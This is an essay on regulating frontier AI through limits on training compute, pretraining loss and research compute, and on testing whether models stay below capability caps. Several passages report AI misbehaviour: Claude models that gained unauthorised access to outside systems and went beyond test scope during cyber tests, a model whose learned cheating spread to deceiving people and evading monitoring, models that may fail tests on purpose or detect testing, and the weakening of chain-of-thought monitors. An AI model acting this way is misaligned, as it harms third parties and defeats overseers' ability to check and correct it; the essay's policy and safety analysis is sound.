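Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same data and methods, so their scores show what extra compute achieves by itself. The equation they fitted is

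capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures the benefit of compute and *b* the quality of the methods. They found an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, two years after a limit of 10²⁶ operations is set, a developer could stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed 6² × 10²⁶ = 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the limit by then to 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

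The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Each family contained only four models, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. An earlier study put the rate at about threefold. Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a limit of 10²⁶ permits after two years, in compute at the original efficiency | Limit that would hold capability constant |
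|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Even the slowest of these rates makes a fixed limit too loose within a few years. Aguirre proposed his ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025. At a sixfold improvement per year, a run of that size in December 2026 could achieve what would have taken about 23 times as much compute when he proposed the ban. The limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be as strict as it was at first. Aguirre foresaw this problem and would let an international agency lower the limit as methods improve.

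On Ho and colleagues' scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute had been held constant. So if a limit had stopped developers from increasing their training compute, progress might have continued at a little over half its usual speed. It could have been slower, since researchers would have had fewer large runs on which to try new methods.

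GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If so, a compute limit set between the two amounts would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Aguirre had put the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so almost two years later, much better models still fit within the same range. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have exempted most of the 2026 Claude models.

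Sam McCandlish of Anthropic drew the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that rules relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, since it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

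*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on counting compute, because a secret project needs fewer chips if frontier models take less compute to train. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, may have needed 3 × 10²⁶, and that with this year's better methods it would need about 10²⁶. If so, a compute limit could still cover the most capable models for now, but it would have to be lower than people thought a year ago and keep falling.

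### Why lowering the limit gets harder

Lowering the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would require a regulator to watch many smaller companies and some universities, as well as a few very large companies. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost eightfold a year.

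As training methods improve, the runs eventually become too small to detect. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they could do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, or 1/500 of what is needed to train a 10²⁶-operation model. But if better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a year on 16 chips would be enough after about three and a half years of progress. If they cut it threefold each year, that would take between five and six years.

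This is the main reason why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods as well as training. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they fear that without them ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They also worry about sudden improvements. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like that could make a limit ineffective with little warning.

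A regulator would also struggle to know how far to lower the limit. Companies keep their best methods secret, and even the published estimates would justify anything from no reduction to a 2,500-fold reduction after two years. A regulator could instead define the limit in terms of pretraining loss, which falls when methods improve as well as when compute rises, though Kaplan sees drawbacks in that too.

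### Compute that a pretraining limit misses

A limit that counts only pretraining ignores reinforcement learning. Suppose the 200-billion-weight model makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Writing the attempts takes 2 operations per weight per token, and training on all of them takes another 6, so the total is

8 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

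That is only about 4% of pretraining compute, but it rises to over 40% if the attempts are ten times as long, as they may be on harder problems. A drafter can account for this by counting the compute from every stage of training. Anthropic's figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning.

Adding up the compute used across stages is harder when different people carry them out. Someone could download a finished model and train it further without doing a large run of their own. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical threshold for banning this, at 10²³ operations of further training. The example above would exceed that tenfold even with the shorter attempts.

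Limits on training compute don't cover the compute a model uses to answer. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it reasoned for longer. Aguirre's limit on running speed helps a little, but it restricts how fast a system works, not for how long. A system running at 10²⁰ operations a second for a month would use 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic needed to train most of this year's Claude models. Developers can also train the next model on long answers that took a lot of compute to produce, which is why Aguirre's accounting includes the compute used to generate training data.

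### Capping the compute used for research

A single training run now accounts for a small share of what a leading company spends. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of a company's compute is used to serve customers, but a lot is used for experiments that produce better methods, and a limit on the size of each run does not restrict those experiments.

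*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments, data generation, training, and running AI agents that help with any of these. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way, and most of that would move to serving customers and to safety research. The company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover.

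Greenblatt's model of AI research suggests that cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute would slow software progress to roughly 52% of its former speed. But a little over three times as much labour would make up for the loss, and AI may soon supply that. The cap also allows more research compute as the company grows. If total compute quadruples each year, as Anthropic's spending has, 15% of next year's total is 60% of this year's, nearly as much as the company used for research before the cap. That is still far less than it would have used next year without the cap.

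A research cap of this kind would delay a company from passing human level, but not prevent it. Its great advantage is that nobody has to know how much compute corresponds to human level. It also slows the search for better methods, which make a limit on training runs less effective over time.

Defining capabilities research is harder than counting operations. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to the people building its successor. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can use the freed compute for safety work and serving customers, but they would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Counting doubtful cases this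 way seems right for a rule that companies will try to get around, although it would discourage some safety work.

A California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research, starting in April 2027. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December 2026, and it doesn't yet specify the percentage. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers would also have to wait before using a new model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to do research.

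Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* they object to its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Companies could do their research with smaller models, which would escape the waiting period and perhaps the cap. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Lifland and colleagues think methods already improve fast enough for a new model under the threshold to beat the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

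## Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss avoids the main weakness of a limit on compute, which is that a regulator has to keep tightening it as methods improve. Better methods also lower loss, so a loss limit already accounts for them. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies base common limits partly on loss, and published OpenAI's figures. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three drawbacks of a loss limit.

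### What the number measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its loss, a developer runs the model on text it hasn't trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and what counts is the probability it gave to "chocolate".

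Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average, the loss, is 0.73. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, because a correct token that the model gave a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum.

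Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.70 is a perplexity of e^0.70, or about 2.01, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In debates about limits, people often say "perplexity" when they are quoting the loss.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, by giving shorter codes to tokens the model rated more likely. The text takes about loss / ln 2 bits per token, which is 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.01 bits at 0.70. To reach a lower loss, the model has to learn more of the patterns in the text, which is why Pachocki treats loss as a measure of general intelligence.

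Loss can also be measured without choosing tools or a harness, and a developer can watch it fall during a training run and stop before it reaches a limit. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. OpenAI has been able to use the same loss measure since GPT-3.5, whereas benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right.

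### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with some of these loss values.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
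| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

When OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to open problems began appearing one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects developers may not be testing for them.

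He also expects monitoring to get worse as loss falls. Developers now rely heavily on programs that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, or can tell when someone is testing it.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Nobody would cross the limit before reaching the milestone. They would then agree on a new limit and milestone. This resembles the second of OpenAI's two principles, that a company should show sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

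The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and Pachocki doesn't say that the first limit should be there. He also doesn't say who would decide whether a new monitor is good enough. That may be harder to settle than where to set the limit, because a company whose model has reached the limit has a strong reason to judge its own monitor adequate. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, the first limit would either last for many years or be relaxed for bad reasons.

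### How soon loss could reach 0.70

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR pointed out that loss had started falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and about seven times as fast after it, by about 0.156 a year.

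The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to agree on a limit. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876. To get from there to 0.70, loss has to fall by 0.176, which takes

- 0.176 / 0.022 = 8 years at the slower rate;
- 0.176 / 0.156 ≈ 1.13 years, or between 13 and 14 months, at the faster one.

OpenAI is already much closer than that. A model at 0.76 has only 0.06 to go, which would take less than five months at the faster rate. In a year at that rate, loss would fall further than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, so yearly reviews would be of little use.

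It is less clear that the faster rate will last. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured loss and not from a real change in progress. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set is less of a problem if every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. But it can't show whether loss has fallen equally fast on other kinds of text.

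That could be a problem here, because the test consists entirely of code. A developer that puts more code into its training data will get a lower loss on code even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. If OpenAI did this in early 2026, which the figures alone can't rule out, some of the bend reflects a change in its training data.

Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the graph may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it produces 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, a clear improvement on 0.91 that the graph wouldn't show. Correcting for this would make the slow period look less slow,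 but it wouldn't remove a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around that time.

The bend could also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods and computers it had accumulated in the meantime, so loss fell quickly for several months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

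The individual values fit this story fairly well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the slower rate. It then stayed about the same through GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4. METR's first line therefore averages a sharp drop and a long flat stretch. If the flat stretch was a stall and the latest drop is a recovery, the average over the whole period is probably a better guide than either line. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.058 a year.

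| Yearly fall in loss | From 0.876 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 8 years | 2 years 9 months |
| 0.058 (average over about four years) | 3 years | About 1 year |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 13 to 14 months | Under 5 months |

Even if gw's explanation is right, companies that want a limit at 0.70 have about a year to agree on it. They have less time if AI now does enough of the research to sustain the faster rate.

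### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation that created the original index, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared with the public ones.

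| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The same problem arises with Anthropic's models, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

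Loss still matters to capability, though. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which is the fairer comparison because neither was a reasoning model. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. On this view, a limit on loss would also restrict reinforcement learning somewhat, because a weaker base model solves fewer of the problems it could learn from.

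OpenAI's record suggests that reinforcement learning can take a model a long way while its loss stays the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the graph that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, attributes the acceleration in the capability index during that period to OpenAI's models. So capability grew faster while loss was nearly flat. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but otherwise hardly affected OpenAI for almost three years.

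The other two drawbacks Kaplan lists are that, once a limit existed, companies could manipulate the number and could shift their efforts into reinforcement learning.

### Raising the loss on purpose

A company that wants to stay above a loss limit has to make its model look worse at prediction without making it less useful. Kaplan points out that the company can change the measured loss through its choice of training data and test format. Stein-Perlman likewise expects that a company could easily raise a model's loss while only trivially harming the abilities it cares about.

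Here is a small example of one way to do this. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each point in a text. Model A's top token is right 90% of the time, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.90. The developer then lowers this probability to 0.70 without changing which token ranks first. The table also includes model B, whose top token is right slightly more often but is assigned far too high a probability.

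| | Favourite is right | Stated probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| Model A, made less confident | 90% | 0.70 | 0.441 |
| Model B | 92% | 0.99 | 0.378 |

The less confident version of A makes the same choices as the original if it always picks its most probable option, but its loss is more than a third higher. With a limit at 0.40, the developer could get the model approved by making it underconfident. Model B has a higher loss than the original A although it is right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, in general, when a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise enough to match, or selecting by perplexity will favour the less accurate model.

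An inspector with access to the model could undo this trick by rescaling its probabilities to minimize the loss. It is harder to catch a developer that leaves material out of pretraining and teaches it later. For instance, a company could pretrain a model on very little code, have its loss tested on code, and then train it on the missing code in a stage the company doesn't call pretraining. A rule would have to say where pretraining ends, or require another test after every later stage that involves predicting text.

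Davidmanheim, replying to Stein-Perlman, agrees that a company could easily sabotage its loss on a known set of text, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures. This seems right if an outside body picks the text and keeps it secret. Companies already try to score well on benchmarks because customers look at them, and a company that wants to fail one can have its model answer badly. By contrast, raising the loss on every kind of text, in a way that survives rescaling, probably requires making the model somewhat worse.

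### Pushing companies towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. A company that has reached the limit can still improve its models through reinforcement learning, so it would put more of its money and researchers there. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the reward is badly designed.

Anthropic has some evidence that learned cheating can spread to other behavior. According to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), the company reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations its training hadn't covered. A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't detect any of these changes.

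The argument is a good one against limiting loss alone, but it doesn't show that companies should leave loss unlimited. Companies already have strong reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, and that training works better on a model with lower loss. Whether a limit increases the danger depends on how much extra reinforcement learning it causes and how much weaker the underlying models are. Kaplan's figures don't measure either. A second limit, on the compute used for reinforcement learning, would address the shift to reinforcement learning more directly.

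Another difficulty is that, as Lorica notes, companies could spend the period at the limit looking for better ways to train. Such methods wouldn't let anyone legally pretrain past the limit, which is the advantage of limiting loss rather than compute, but they would make the limit cheap enough for many more companies to reach. A regulator could keep the same limit but would have to monitor more developers. Loss is also harder to monitor than compute, because outsiders can see large numbers of chips but only people who can run the model know its loss.

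### Why companies can't compare their figures

Loss is an average per token, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage.

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Total for the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Company B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 |

Company B's loss per token is much lower, but its model predicts the passage slightly worse. Total loss measures how well a model predicts the passage, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole passage. Company B's tokens are shorter, so each is easier to guess, but there are more of them. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, company B would have to stop, while company A could continue even though its model is the better predictor.

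Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar situation. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore has an interest in opposing a per-token limit, though Kaplan's most damaging examples are OpenAI's own models. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended Pachocki's post online, answered that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the effect of the tokenizer. If the passage has 1,000 characters, company A scores 0.200 and company B scores 0.208.

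The choice of text causes more trouble, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves, meaning how fast loss falls over time. The slopes still depend on how each company splits text into tokens. If both companies in the example improve enough to reduce the total loss on the passage by 10, the loss per token falls by 0.040 at company A and 0.031 at company B.

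Measuring every model's loss on the same text would help, but it would favour companies that train on similar text. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data of each year. Because the training data varied, they couldn't compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset, so they used ten benchmarks instead. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times. Their models were tiny by current standards, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations. If the finding also holds for large models, most pretraining progress comes from changes in training data, which also make loss hardest to compare.

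A common test could reduce the bias by using many kinds of secret text, including some from fields that no company concentrates on. Without a common test, each company can still promise not to go below a certain loss on its own test. Kaplan reads Pachocki as proposing that companies use the measure individually like this, and Mowshowitz thinks that how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first. But each company would be setting its own limit in its own units, and its rivals could not tell whether that limit was as strict as theirs.

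### Kaplan's alternative

According to oaoage, Kaplan would use three measures together: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two of them directly concern the danger he says he wants to prevent, which is recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

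Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan accepts that loss is informative. They differ mainly about which measure should come first. Loss is available during pretraining, but a capability score requires a fully trained model and proper testing. A company could use loss as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether it may use the model.

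Any rule with several measures also has to specify how they combine. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 145. If the rule stops models that cross either limit, it stops o3 for its score and GPT-4.5 for its loss, but if it only stops models that cross both, it stops neither. Stopping models that cross either limit covers more of the dangerous ones, but it also gives companies more to argue about, because a single doubtful measurement can hold up a model.

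### No known loss for human level

A loss limit can keep models from becoming much better predictors than some existing model. It can't yet serve as a human-level cap, because nobody has found the loss that corresponds to human level.

Having people take the same test wouldn't establish a human-level loss for code. They would have to state a probability for every next token, which programmers don't do, and a person may write excellent code but be poor at guessing what somebody else wrote. The result would measure how well people predict code, while a cap is meant to limit what models can do.

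An earlier attempt started from imitation. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed what they called the Direct Approach, which Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains as a test of how long a model can write before a perfect judge recognises that the writer isn't human. The judge gains evidence with each token, at a rate roughly equal to the model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. To be 100 to 1 sure, the judge needs about

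ln 100 / excess loss

tokens. With an excess loss of 0.01, that is about 460 tokens, or roughly a page. With 0.001, it is 4,600. If human level means writing a whole scientific paper that nobody could tell from a human one, this gives a loss to aim for.

Liu estimated that training a scaled-up GPT to that standard would cost about 200 years of the world's total economic output. Less than three years later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The estimate was for perfect imitation, and models turned out to need far less than that to do important science. A cap at that level of loss would have allowed all of this year's mathematical results.

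The calculation also needs the loss of a perfect predictor, which is unknown. Parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so loss can't fall to zero. KIberblick lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits. If the minimum for OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the error that better prediction could remove. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only a fifth. Equal reductions in the loss limit could therefore allow very different gains in ability, and the gains would get larger as loss approached the minimum.

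That leaves testing finished models to see which loss goes with which ability. OpenAI's experience answers this roughly for mathematics. Its model at about 0.76 solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, so if human level means the level of the best mathematicians, models had passed it before they reached the 0.68 to 0.70 window. A limit at 0.70 would allow models well above human level in mathematics, and it might be above or below human level in other fields. The loss that goes with a given ability would also change with every advance in reinforcement learning, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph.

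## Testing whether a model is below the limit

Any cap on capability requires testing finished models. Even if the cap is written in terms of compute or loss, someone has to learn which abilities go with a given amount of either. Testers can show that a model is above a limit on ability more easily than they can show that it is below one. One success at a forbidden task proves that the model can do it, but a failure may mean that it can't, that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, that it was unlucky, or that it failed on purpose.

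OpenAI faced this problem before it released GPT-6 Astra. Under its safety policy, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and it stepped up its work on safeguards and security to match. A cap likewise needs to presume that a model is over the limit until tests show otherwise. If regulators had to prove that a model was over the limit, developers would gain by testing as little as possible. The presumption will sometimes hold back a model that is below the limit, but the developer can make that less likely by paying for better tests.

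### Tasks and human baselines

The test tasks have to resemble whatever the drafters want to prevent. If they fear attacks on well-defended systems, a puzzle with a planted flaw is a poor test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a closer match called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

Testing for a cap on general ability requires ordinary work tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee there, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. An earlier round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A cap that relied on this test alone would permit all six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which can break into a hardened company network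 without help.

Testers also need a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks with the same tools and time. Experts are expensive, so testers sometimes estimate the baseline instead of measuring it. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

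Suppose 20 experts each spend 20 hours on a task at $100 an hour, for a total of $40,000, and 12 of them succeed. Their true success rate could be from 36% to 81%, at 95% confidence, so a model that succeeds 70% of the time might be better or worse than they are. To narrow the range to ten points either way, the testers would need about 92 experts and $184,000. But they only have to do this once for each task, and can then write the limit as a fixed success rate.

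### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A tester who had run GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with only the standard harness would have certified it as much weaker than the system people could go on to use.

Testers can check for untapped ability by varying how much computation the model gets. AISI plots the number of steps a model completes in The Last Ones against the tokens it has used, up to 100 million. If the line is still rising when the budget runs out, a bigger budget would probably produce a better result. A model may also score below its ability if testers lack the time to adapt their tools to it. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate models with downloadable weights for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

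To check that a model is below a cap, testers should try at least as hard to bring out its capabilities as the most determined user will. They have to switch off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that can't. Someone who steals the weights may also be able to train the refusals away.

But testing without safeguards is dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet. In 9 of 43 runs at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment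 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. A regulator who demands full elicitation therefore also has to demand secure test facilities.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* each time it tries a task, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* failures and no success, testers can reject any value of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is

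*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The table also shows the cost at $85 per attempt. The Decoder reports the $85 as AISI's figure for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Failures without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 60 | About 5% | $5,100 |
| 300 | 1% | $25,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 |

A model that fails a task 60 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 5%. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, testers need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%).

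The danger of a 1% success rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below about 10%, the success rate has to be no more than 0.1%. Testers need 3,000 failures in a row to show that, about 30 times as many attempts as the attacker makes. This is practical for cheap tasks (a run of the same length with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19) but impractical for tasks that need a laboratory. Real attackers may get fewer tries than testers assume, since a failed attack can alert the defenders.

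The formula also overstates how much testers learn if their tries aren't independent. Suppose they make six tries at each of ten tasks, and a model that fails a task once always fails it. Then the testers have only ten independent results, and the model's success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be as high as 26%, rather than 5%. If their software lacks a tool that the model needs, all 60 failures may have that same cause, in which case the testers learn almost nothing about the model.

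Testers can save money by stopping early when the results are clear. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. For a cap, testers should also fix a minimum number of tries beforehand, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually have a stable score of zero for the first 50 tries.

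### Combining many tests into an index

A benchmark can't distinguish between models that get everything right, or between models that get everything wrong. Capability indices cover a wider range by combining easy and hard benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which supplied Kaplan's capability scores, uses 41 of them, according to Epoch AI. Its central formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

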